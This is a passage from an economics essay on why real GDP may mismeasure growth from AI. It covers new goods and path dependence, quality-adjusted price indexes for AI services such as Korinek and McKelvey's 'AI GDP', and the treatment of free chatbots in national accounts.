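If nobody had invented the new good, measured output would have grown 2% a year, then 30%, then 100%. After ten years of doubling annually in the last phase, it would be about 68,600 times its level at the breakthrough. In the world with both goods, it would be only about 74 times that level and would never double within a year. Yet people are far better off with both goods, and those with only the old good would need about 89 more doublings of it to be as well off.

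With the same tastes, measured growth also depends on which good grows first. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each good and ends with 16 units of the old good and 3 of the new. If the old good grows first, it takes half of spending throughout its rise, so its sixteenfold increase multiplies measured output by 16^(1/2) = 4. The increase in the new good then doubles output, for a total factor of 8. If the new good grows first, output doubles, but the old good's share of spending falls to a quarter, so its sixteenfold increase multiplies output by only 16^(1/4) = 2, for a total factor of 4. If an economy grew along the first path and then shrank back along the second, its measured output would double even though it ended with exactly what it started with.

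### Food and string quartets

In the utility function above, people never tire of the new good, which may seem contrived. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, written with the Charles Jones of the weak-links model, use tastes that are easier to believe. Each good has a ceiling on the utility it can give, because nobody gets unlimited enjoyment from apples or phones in a single day. Total utility is the sum over all the goods that exist, and the utility from a quantity *c* of one good is

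*u*(*c*) = *ū* + (*c* + *c̄*)^(1−θ)/(1−θ), with θ > 1.

Here *ū* is the ceiling on utility, θ controls how quickly people approach it, and *c̄* is a constant chosen so that consuming none of the good gives zero utility. With θ = 2 and a ceiling of 1, the function simplifies to *c*/(1 + *c*).

Such tastes aren't homothetic. With two goods, a person prefers one unit of the first (utility 0.50) to a tenth of a unit of each (0.18). If both bundles become a hundred times larger, the preference reverses, and the person prefers ten units of each good (1.82) to a hundred units of the first (0.99).

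In the example, the economy starts with only food, and food output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. Economic growth falls to a weighted average of 5% and 1%. As food becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than the price of quartets, and spending shifts toward quartets until growth approaches 1%. If people start with one unit of each good and have the simplified tastes above, growth is 3% at first, about 2% after fifty years and 1.1% after a century.

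Trammell points out that if the quartets then disappear, measured output can only fall, even though food is as plentiful as it would have been if quartets had never existed. The table gives figures for this case using the simplified tastes. It holds quartets at one unit while they exist, to keep the arithmetic short, and assumes that statisticians update the weights continuously.

| Stage | Food | Quartets | Utility | Measured output | Measured output if quartets never existed |
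| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Quartets arrive | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Food becomes abundant | 100 | 1 | 1.49 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Quartets disappear | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 100 |

Both economies end with 100 units of food and nothing else, but measured output is 100 in one and 0.12 in the other. The second economy's measured output has fallen to an eighth of its starting level, even though it has a hundred times as much food. Most of its growth in food added little to measured output because food was then a small part of spending, while the loss of quartets counted almost in full because they took almost all of spending at the time.

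Trammell and Jones say it doesn't help to answer, as some economists would, that GDP was meant to measure production and not welfare. The last row of the table shows why, since two economies with identical production differ in measured output by a factor of about 800. That case is extreme, because important goods seldom vanish altogether. But the third row requires only a valuable invention whose supply grows more slowly than the supply of older goods, and there the better-off economy has about an eighth of the other's measured output.

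### Every good explodes and growth stays constant

This can happen even if new goods are not slow-growing. Trammell also has a model in which the supply of every good eventually becomes infinite while real GDP grows at a constant rate for ever. He compares this to books. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free in any quantity, so the supply of that book is in effect already infinite, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than collecting more copies.

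The model has an endless line of goods, numbered continuously from 0 upward. At time *t*, every good with a number up to *t* is free. A good that will become free after a further time *i* has a productivity of 1/*i*, meaning that a dollar buys 1/*i* units of it, so its productivity grows without limit as *i* approaches 0. Consuming *x* units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−*x*), which has a ceiling of 1, and total utility is the sum over all goods. Each person spends a quarter of a dollar at every moment.

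With those numbers, people buy −ln(*i*) units of a good that is *i* away from being free, and none of any good more than 1 away. Spending on the good is −*i* ln(*i*), and dividing by the quarter-dollar budget gives its weight in total spending, −4*i* ln(*i*). As time passes *i* falls, so the quantity grows at the proportional rate 1/(−*i* ln(*i*)). The weight times the growth rate is always 4:

| Years until free | Units per dollar | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth per year |
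| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

The weights are densities, so they add up to 1 over the range from 0 to 1. Total growth is the sum of weight times growth over that range, which is 4, or 400% a year. A good that is about to become free grows at an enormous rate, but people spend hardly anything on it. Newer goods take the places of older ones, so the pattern of spending is the same at every date and the growth rate never changes.

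The 400% growth rate depends on the unit of time. If goods took a century to travel the distance they travel here in a year, growth would be 4% a year. This also limits what the model implies about AI, because if AI brought every good to its explosion twice as quickly and changed nothing else, measured growth would double. Under the model, GDP growth cannot be inferred from the growth of any fixed list of goods, since each good on the list can explode without changing the total.

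Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth slowed and new kinds of goods became the main source of growth. He cites the economist James Bessen, who found that some important categories of goods took a rising share of GDP as they became more abundant, then a falling share as people had nearly all they wanted. This pattern fits the model, but it could also fit other explanations of steady growth.

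### Baumol's cost disease and missing consumer surplus

The falling share of food is the mechanism of Baumol's cost disease, and Trammell and Jones use that name for their example. In discussions of AI, people usually cite Baumol to argue that some human-only service, such as handmade crafts or live performance, will hold growth back. A common reply is that no such service seems important enough to do that. Trammell thinks this reply misses his point, because new goods can produce the same effect even after machines have automated every task.

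The argument also differs from the common criticism that GDP leaves out consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay. When a new product arrives at a price well below what some buyers would have paid, conventional statistics miss the gain from those first purchases. Surveys that ask how much money people would accept to give up a product could in principle measure that gain. In Trammell's two-good case there is no such gain, because the new good is at first just expensive enough that nobody buys it. A statistical agency with perfect information would still report growth of 1.5%.

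Trammell's argument weakens some forecasters' reassurance that official statistics would probably show explosive growth if it happened. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments about whether AI will push growth above 30% a year, considers whether the statistics might miss such growth because agencies are slow to include new products or because free digital goods go uncounted. It judges this unlikely, mainly because competent agencies would have to make large, predictable errors and never correct them. That is a fair answer to the complaint about surplus, but it doesn't apply to Trammell's argument, in which the agencies make no errors.

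### Riedel's objection

In the comments on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that automation has nothing to do with the result. He kept the same utility function but made both goods available from the start, with productivity growing quickly in the old good and slowly in the new one. People buy only the old good until they have one unit of it. Growth then declines from the fast rate to the slow one, for example from 10% to about 1%. If a technology raised both rates fivefold, to 50% and 5%, growth would still end up at 5%, below where it began.

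So the slowdown happens because people have had enough of the old good, and nothing about AI makes that more likely to coincide with automation. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide, and that we would learn more about future growth by introspecting about what people and other intelligent beings want than by guessing which products automation will bring. The only product he could think of that an economy could never make without full automation, however long it grew, was a handmade painting of the fully automated economy.

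Trammell accepted that the effect is "basically Baumol" if the new good was always possible and merely too expensive. He also agreed that if AI only made the economy move faster along the path it was already on, GDP growth would reliably rise a lot. But he doubts that AI would do only that. The advances that automate existing production would probably also make different products possible, with productivity growing at different rates, so it would be no coincidence if spending shifted when automation arrived. At 30% growth, the economy would also soon be thousands of times larger, so the shift could happen anywhere along the way and would not have to happen near today's level of income. He changed the post's title to mention new goods as well as automation.

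Trammell still said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, though he said they could add to it if their output grew faster than average. Riedel replied that the result needs extreme assumptions, such as one good whose value to people never diminishes. Trammell answered with the model of goods that become free one after another, which treats every good alike and gives each a ceiling.

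Riedel seems right about the source of the effect, and Trammell seems right that it could accompany AI. How likely it is depends on which goods people will want once they have plenty of the current ones, and on how quickly machines can make them. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, argued that new goods have historically needed a lot of human labour, which kept their productivity growth low. If AI's new products need mostly capital, he doesn't expect their productivity to stall as it does in the two-good case. Trammell replied that the effect doesn't require slow growth in the new goods, as his other model shows. But in that model faster progress along the same line of goods does raise GDP growth, so the case for slow measured GDP growth after full automation still needs a reason why AI would change the mix of goods in a way that slows growth.

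Trammell offers two such reasons. If researchers divide their effort among more goods, each good improves more slowly. And where producers learn by making things, they may learn slowly when a new good is still expensive, because few units are sold. There are many counterexamples, and he acknowledges that recent inventions such as semiconductors have grown much faster than old goods such as musical performances.

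### Countries, decades and possible futures

Countries with higher GDP per person are nearly always better places to live, which is puzzling if real GDP is so unreliable. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) built a broader measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality, and found that it is highly correlated with GDP per person across countries. There were important exceptions, such as Western Europe, where living standards were considerably closer to American ones than GDP suggests.

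Trammell accepts these correlations but argues that they are little help with the comparison forecasters need. Suppose that output of food grows 5% a year, quartets 2.5%, haircuts 1.67%, and the *n*th good invented (5/*n*)%. If invention stops at the *n*th good, GDP growth eventually settles at (5/*n*)%, because spending ends up on the slowest-growing good. An economy that invents only food grows at 5%, and one that invents ten goods eventually grows at 0.5%. Every additional good makes people better off, so across these possible futures, more prosperous economies always have slower long-run GDP growth.

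Even in this constructed example, GDP and welfare are correlated in the usual ways. At any one date all countries can buy the same kinds of goods, so those with a higher GDP have more of everything. If bad weather cuts production of every good by 10% in some years, GDP and welfare are both lower in those years. Both also rise from one century to the next. An economist who had studied only the historical record would see GDP tracking prosperity everywhere, but would be wrong to use it to choose between two possible technologies. Trammell's claim about the real world is weaker. He says that if a phone call from 2046 told us which of two random futures had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. He doesn't try to estimate how often, since that would require agreed probabilities for all the paths technology might follow.

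Trammell and Jones try to measure how much the new goods of the past have contributed without using real GDP. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that people demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who would give up more money to avoid the same risk either has more to live for or values money less, and interest rates help to separate the two. By this method, lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas it roughly doubled according to a conventional calculation from measured consumption. They suggest that new and better goods account for the difference by raising the upper limit on utility. The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. If the right rate is four percentage points above that on short-term government debt, the same method implies that utility has fallen by more than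 half.

Trammell concedes one use for real GDP, close to Christiano's reason for choosing it. If the share of money people spend on something is a decent guide to the share of their attention it gets, GDP growth may be a tolerable measure of how fast the world feels like it is changing. Path dependence is less of a fault here, because a change from one way of life to another can feel more or less wild depending on the steps in between. In the last phase of the two-good case, people spend almost all their money on something that has stopped improving, so 1.5% growth may describe their experience quite well.

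It would describe the strategic situation badly. Capacity to make the old good is doubling every year, so if that good is something like steel or drones, a government that wanted a lot of it could soon have it.

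## Quality adjustment and the price of AI services

Statisticians can find out what customers spend on AI services, but to deflate that spending they need the price of a service of constant quality. AI companies usually charge by the token, which is roughly a word fragment. A million tokens from a 2026 model can do work that a million tokens from a 2023 model couldn't, so the price per token leaves out improvements in quality. Estimates of how fast the constant-quality price falls range from 7% a year to a factor of several hundred, and the choice of estimate greatly changes how much real output the same spending implies.

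### Matched models and hedonic regressions

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to follow the same products over time. A matched-model index compares each model's price this month with its price last month and averages the changes. Quality differences don't distort the comparison, because the product is the same, but the index misses the effect of a better product replacing an old one.

A hedonic index uses a regression of prices on the measured quality of the products. In its basic form,

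log *p* = α + *βθ* + *δₜ*,

where *p* is the price, *θ* is quality, *β* is how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of quality, and *δₜ* is the effect of the month. The change in *δₜ* is the change in price at constant quality.

Suppose that in January a company sells a model of capability 1 for $2 and a model of capability 2 for $4, so the price doubles with each unit of capability. In February it replaces them with new models, one of capability 2 for $2 and one of capability 3 for $4. A matched-model index can't compare the two months because no model was sold in both, and if prices stay the same afterwards, it never records a change. A regression of price on capability shows that the price at any given capability has halved.

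In compiling American consumer prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software and makes no hedonic adjustment, according to *The Price of Intelligence*. Its author, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, estimated how much this method would miss in AI. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and fitted a single capability score to 4,605 results on standard tests of AI models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model indexes fell 7% a year, while his main hedonic index fell about 40% a year. The average posted price rose 7% a year, so the hedonic index fell entirely because better models arrived at similar prices. Half of its fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and models already on sale contributed almost nothing in those months.

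The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on how well it measures quality. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones, and six of them showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it roughly halved the estimated price of a unit of capability in two of his three versions of the calculation. Across all the versions, the quality-adjusted price falls by between 29% and 59% a year. The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on the distances between models. In the example above, if the February models' true capabilities were 1.5 and 2.5, the quality-adjusted price fell by 29% rather than by half.

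### The price of light and the growth of the world economy

Light is an easier case than AI because physicists can measure it in lumens. William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) uses this unit to compare lighting from open fires to fluorescent bulbs. In 1800, a worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of candlelight, a little more than a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. By 1992, less than half a second of work bought the same amount. Conventional price indexes tracked the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity but largely missed the increase in how much light people got from them. Nordhaus estimated that these indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or nearly 4 percentage points a year.

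If lighting takes 1% of spending, the share rule implies that even an error that large puts real GDP growth off by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's more important claim was that many other goods, such as transport and medicine, have the same problem to some degree. He guessed that real wages had risen at least three times as much since 1800 as conventional figures showed.

Brad DeLong built this argument into his preferred world-output series. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) explains that DeLong started from population estimates and a simple relation, which seems to hold at low incomes, between population growth and output per person. This method doesn't account for new goods, so DeLong followed Nordhaus and allowed for roughly an extra fourfold rise in output per person since 1800.

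The allowance for new goods adds two doublings over two centuries, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is small beside the 19% annual growth needed to double output in four years. But the whole allowance falls in the industrial era, so it makes the historical acceleration of growth look sharper. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used the preferred series, which includes the allowance. He found that output doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 6 to 15 years under industry, depending on the model, and speculated that another such jump could make output double within weeks. Christiano used the "ex-Nordhaus" version, which leaves out the part of the acceleration that comes from valuing new goods. That is a conservative choice, although the allowance would matter most if AI invented goods very quickly.

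### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) adjust for quality across the whole American AI sector. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research in his other posts. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

Korinek and McKelvey begin with electricity, because the amount of computing that a given mix of chips does is proportional to the power it draws. They use projections of data-centre power use and records of which chips the data centres contain to work out how many hours each type of chip runs. They then multiply those hours by the lowest contract rental rate they could find for each type, held constant over time, to get an imputed cost of computing. A second estimate, from worldwide chip sales, gives faster growth (291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025). They consider the two estimates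 consistent after allowing for the difference in geography.

Computing capacity grew 212% in 2024 and 214% in 2025, faster than spending, which implies that a dollar of rent bought about 30% more computing each year. Epoch AI (2026) finds that performance per dollar spent on new AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. The two rates are consistent, since a stock that includes older chips should improve more slowly than new purchases. Korinek and McKelvey warn that counting arithmetic operations misses improvements in chips' memory and connections. The omission appears to matter, because later figures from Epoch AI show the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

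Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for quality. Data on how companies divide their computing are scarce, so they assume that half goes to training models and other research, and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. They make a separate adjustment for each:

- For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance, take the cheapest model in each tier, and chain a Fisher price index from month to month. The price per token falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. Models also write longer answers, by a factor of 2.2 a year, so the price of an answer falls about 16-fold, or 94%. With spending up 2.4-fold, real inference output rises about 39-fold a year.
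- For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two thirds a year. With physical computing up 3.1-fold, real training output rises nearly ninefold.

They report total growth in quality-adjusted AI output of 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. These figures are arithmetic averages of inference and training growth, as in a Laspeyres index with equal shares. A Fisher index with the same shares gives the geometric mean, an 18.5-fold rise, or growth of about 1,750%, which is about a quarter less than reported.

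Korinek and McKelvey calculate "AI GDP" from output by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island sells AI services to everyone else, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. AI GDP is what the island produces minus those imports. Chips and data centres cancel out because they count as both imports and investment. They set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, based on what they know of AI companies' margins.

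| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on computing | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| AI GDP at current prices | $42bn | $102bn | $251bn |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |
| Real AI GDP at 2023 prices | $42bn | $1.1tn | $31.2tn |

The $251 billion figure is about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines. It is essentially the estimated cost of computing, scaled up, rather than a record of what customers paid, so it has the advantage of including free chatbot use. The last row, like Trammell's ocean of orange juice, is an abundant quantity valued at an old price. It would make AI about as large as the whole American economy in 2025.

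In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) name algorithmic progress as the largest force behind the growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips. Algorithmic progress is also the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can count it the way they count chips.

### What it would add to American growth

Standard accounts treat most AI services as inputs to other firms' products, so a fall in their price doesn't raise real GDP directly. But suppose all AI GDP were final output, and the rest of the American economy stayed at $29.1 trillion, roughly its 2024 size. Between 2024 and 2025, AI GDP rises from $102 billion to $251 billion at current prices, and its quantity rises 27.6-fold. AI's share of spending rises from 0.35% to 0.85%.

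| Index | Calculation | Real growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | 0.35% × 26.6 | 9.3% |
| Fisher | √(1.093 × 1.008) − 1 | 5.0% |
| Törnqvist | 27.6^0.0060 − 1 | 2.0% |
| Paasche | 1/(1 − 0.85% × 0.964) − 1 | 0.8% |

Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound of 2 percentage points for 2024 and 4 points for 2025, if the quality improvements passed fully into final output. These bounds are close to the Fisher formula's figures of 2.1% for 2024 and 5.0% for 2025.

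These formulas normally give similar results. If the quantity of AI had grown by 10% with spending unchanged, all four would give growth of between 0.032% and 0.035%. The results differ here because the price of a unit of AI falls by 91% in a single step. If the 2024 quantity is one unit, worth $102 billion, the 26.6 extra units are worth $2.7 trillion at the 2024 price (Laspeyres) but only $242 billion at the 2025 price of $9 billion each (Paasche). The true value lies between the two because the price fell as people bought the extra units.

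If a smooth demand curve with constant elasticity passes through both the 2024 and 2025 points, the elasticity is 1.37 and the area under the curve is about $550 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. The Törnqvist index is therefore nearly right, and the annual Fisher index is more than twice what it should be. A Fisher index linked every quarter would give 2.0%. The area calculation assumes that the demand curve did not shift, although some of the extra demand presumably came from people who had just found a use for AI.

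About 2% is a better estimate than 5% for this hypothetical. Two extra percentage points of real growth would be a striking change for the United States, but a small fraction of the growth needed to double output in four years.

### Do other price series agree?

Most of Korinek and McKelvey's result comes from the 16-fold annual fall in the price of an answer, so it matters whether other researchers find a similar fall.

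Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for a fixed level of performance on six benchmarks. Reaching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4 could beat that score for $0.12. Epoch estimates that the price of reaching this score fell 40-fold a year, and its estimates for all the performance levels range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch is less sure they will last. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

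Token prices overstate the fall in the cost of AI if newer models need more tokens for the same job. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition. On the science questions, the fall was much faster at the top of the score range (31-fold) than at the bottom (1.7-fold). The fall was nearly half as fast when the analysis included models that weren't the best value.

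The same study found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its models on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Last year's quality is now available for a fraction of the price, but the best available quality costs more than before because the leading models are larger and use more computing on each question. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per run.

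An output index should treat a customer's move to a more expensive model as the purchase of something new. Korinek and McKelvey's index adds a new top tier only in the month after it appears, so it omits the gain from its introduction. This is the matched-model problem again, for tiers rather than individual models. It biases their estimate of growth downward, but using the cheapest model in each tier biases it upward, because customers don't all switch as soon as a cheaper model appears.

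Researchers also disagree about whether high costs at the frontier will persist. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI companies increasingly get better results by letting models compute for longer, which adds a cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that these costs can be significant in the short run but doubts that they will last, because the price of any given capability falls so fast.

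Prices fall much more slowly in two series. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or annual falls of 47% and 36%. Zhu's 40% is similar. The cheapest price in Zhu's data among models above median capability fell only 37% a year, so his inclusion of expensive models that few people should buy does not seem to explain the difference.

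For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's hedonic index falls 86% a year when every model counts equally and 95% when he weights models by the tokens customers used. The second figure is close to Korinek and McKelvey's 97% fall per token, which is also based on OpenRouter data. Their deflator may therefore be about right for OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models easily, but fall too fast for everyone else. Zhu cautions that these results come from one year and one estimator. His main index also didn't fall at all between January and July 2026, so projecting any of these rates forward would be risky.

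The price of a completed task would be the most useful series, but the evidence on it is poor. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of his paper but has since withdrawn it. He had counts of the tokens used per task only from July or August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month, so the series couldn't show any change in a model's own token use. All twelve of his statistical intervals for the per-task series include zero. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu can't check their estimate because his data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

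The next table recalculates AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 with each price series in place of Korinek and McKelvey's. It applies each series to all of AI GDP, although some cover different years or only inference.

| Price series | Annual fall in price | Törnqvist | Annual Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07-fold | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Zhu, hedonic | 1.7-fold | 0.8% | 0.9% |
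| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5-fold | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10-fold | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, all AI GDP | 11-fold | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Epoch AI, science questions | 40-fold | 2.8% | 16% |
| Epoch AI, fastest milestone | 900-fold | 4.7% | 197% |

In the Törnqvist column, doubling the speed at which prices fall adds only about 0.4 percentage points to growth, because AI's small share of spending limits its contribution. Disagreement over the price series therefore matters less than it first appears to. In the annual Fisher column, however, measured American output nearly triples in one year at Epoch's fastest rate, because of a sector that began with 0.35% of spending. A statistical agency that adopted an aggressive benchmark-based deflator and linked its Fisher index once a year could report a one-year doubling of output that hadn't happened in any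 useful sense.

### What a benchmark score is worth

Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, agrees that agencies could make hedonic adjustments for AI as they do for computers, but he thinks these adjustments measure changes in what firms produce and don't directly measure how much buyers value the changes. More speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little beyond it, so 2,000% more AI doesn't mean 2,000% more value to buyers.

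Taylor is right about the headline figure, but his point is a weaker objection to AI's contribution to real GDP, because a closely linked index gives little weight to extra AI that buyers value little. This is why a 2,658% rise in real AI GDP came to about 2% of GDP in the calculation above.

A harder problem is that benchmark tiers may not describe what customers buy. An office may need a model that makes no errors in its invoices, and a cheaper model that matches the old one on science questions may be less accurate on invoices. The Federal Reserve (2026) makes a related point about measures of how long a task AI can complete. These measures show what is technically feasible, but whether deployment is profitable depends on the cost of running the model and the often large cost of fitting it into a firm's systems. A model with a given benchmark score could therefore be worth very different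 amounts to two firms.

The measured fall in telecommunications prices depends heavily on the unit chosen. Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output*, found that British prices had fallen by somewhat more than a third over five years on one method and by nine tenths or more on a method that counted the data customers used. People who send a hundred times as much data don't get a hundred times as much out of their phones, and it's hard to say how much more they do get. The same problem arises when AI services are measured in tokens.

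Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this. They call the link between benchmarks and economic value uncertain, and they note that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. They guess the split between training and inference from "narrative accounts", and they assume that AI companies' profit margins were stable. They don't claim that mismeasured AI is large enough today to change headline GDP materially. A reader of Import AI, the newsletter in which Jack Clark of Anthropic discussed their results, objected that GDP already includes everything anyone buys. GDP at current prices does miss little apart from free services, but the dispute is over how to convert spending into real output.

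Korinek and McKelvey argue that better semiconductors and the internet mostly complemented human work, so their effect on the economy was limited by what people could do with them. If AI replaces human work, buyers will compare its price with wages and no longer with the price of last year's AI. Korinek and McKelvey think the price of AI services could then fall more slowly or even rise, and that growth in AI capacity would turn into GDP growth much more directly. Official statistics might show little for years and then change abruptly.

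Quality adjustment would make a large difference to measured growth in such a transition. Suppose that spending on AI and its real quantity keep growing at their 2025 rates, that all of AI GDP is final output, and that the rest of the American economy does not grow. On the Törnqvist index, real growth is 5% in 2026, 12% in 2027, 31% in 2028 and 78% in 2029, and output triples in 2030. If statisticians made no quality adjustment and counted each dollar of AI spending as the same amount of output, growth in 2029 would be only 16%.

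| | First four-year doubling complete | First one-year doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With quality adjustment | 2029 | 2030 |
| Without quality adjustment | 2031 | 2033 |

Takeoff counts as slow in both cases, but the dates differ by two or three years. The dates are not forecasts, since they would require AI spending to reach about $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a quarter of the economy. Whether it does depends on how much people and firms want to spend on AI as it gets cheaper, which can't be determined from any of the price series.

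## Free digital goods, unpaid household work and welfare

The calculations so far have all given AI services a price, even if a very low one, but much of the AI that households use is free. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan in May 2025 and about 400 million weekly users. That means just under 4% of users were paying (the paper gives about 3%). The national accounts record no household consumption for the others' use of ChatGPT.

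### A tax adviser and a free chatbot

Suppose every household spends $30,000 a year, including $300 for one consultation with a tax adviser. A free chatbot then starts giving equally good advice, everyone switches to it, and no other price changes. If the advisers sit idle, nominal GDP falls by $300 per household, or 1%. If they find other work and households spend the $300 on what they now produce, nominal GDP stays at $30,000 per household.

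Real GDP also depends on how statisticians treat the chatbot. If they count it as a new product, paid tax advice drops out of the economy and the deflator doesn't change. If they count it as the old product at a price of zero, a price index for the original basket falls to $29,700/$30,000 = 0.99, and dividing nominal GDP by it raises real output.

| | Advisers idle | Advisers find other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
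| Nominal GDP | −1% | 0% |
| Real GDP, chatbot as a new product | −1% | 0% |
| Real GDP, same product at price zero | 0% | +1% |

The bottom row is the sensible one, because households have exactly what they had before while the advisers are idle, and $300 of extra goods once the advisers are working again. But the national accounts normally produce the middle row, because price collectors track the prices of advisers who still charge and never sample the chatbot. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a free good has a measured value of zero however much people use it, and that GDP can have the "wrong sign" when a free good replaces a paid one.

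Treating the chatbot as the old product fails with some price indexes. Tax advice is 1% of spending before the switch and nothing after it. A Törnqvist price index uses the average of the two shares as the exponent, so the term for tax advice is 0^0.005, which is zero. The index multiplies its terms together, so it is zero too, and real output is infinite because one consultation a year became free. Using a tiny price instead of zero doesn't help, because the result depends on the price chosen. With the advisers idle, real output would rise 4.2% if the chatbot cost a cent and 11.7% if it cost a millionth of a cent, although households get the same advice either way. The American consumer price index has the same weakness within most of its basic categories, where it uses geometric averages.

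People also use more of something when it becomes free. Suppose households consult the chatbot ten times a year. Valued at the old price, those consultations are worth $3,000, and real output rises 9% even with the advisers idle. Valued at the new price of zero, they add nothing. The Fisher index, the geometric average of the two measures, gives 4.4%. If demand falls in a straight line from one consultation at $300 to ten at zero, the nine extra ones are worth $1,350 to the household and the right answer is 4.5%, close to the Fisher figure.

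Photography is a large-scale example. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025), a set of slides on the same project, reports that people took 80 billion photos worldwide in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at no cost per photo. At the old price, the 2021 photos would be worth $800 billion. GDP does include camera sales, which fell from 121 million digital cameras in 2010 to 8 million in 2023 as phones replaced them.

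### Who pays for a free answer

Suppose the chatbot's computing costs $2 per household, which the AI company pays to a cloud provider out of its investors' money. The cloud provider's value added rises by $2 and the AI company's falls by $2, so GDP doesn't change.

If a bank pays the company $5 to show advertisements beside the tax advice, the $5 is an intermediate cost to the bank, as wheat is to a baker. If the bank absorbs the cost, its value added falls by as much as the AI company's rises. If it raises its charges instead, nominal consumption rises by $5, but the increase is treated as inflation in the deflator, so real GDP is the same in both cases.

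*Measuring the Impact of Free Goods on Real Household Consumption* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2020) concludes that advertising spending is not an adequate substitute for measuring the benefits of free goods to households. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors give two replies to the common objection that GDP already includes free services through advertising. Wikipedia and most open-source software carry no advertising. Advertisers also pay for the number of viewers, regardless of how much the viewers benefit, so a service that a few people value highly earns less than a trivial one with a large audience.

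Subscriptions pay for some free use, but the accounts count the whole amount as the subscribers' consumption. When companies add AI features to existing software without changing the price, the change should count as an improvement in quality, which lowers the deflator. Brookings' *Counting AI* says that software deflators are often too coarse or too slow to capture this.

### Paying people to give a service up

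GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds an estimate of what free goods are worth to their users. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and his co-authors get the estimate by offering people money to stop using a service. The smallest sum a person would take is her willingness to accept. In symbols, a household's total income in year *t* is

*Tₜ* = *pₜqₜ* + *wₜzₜ*,

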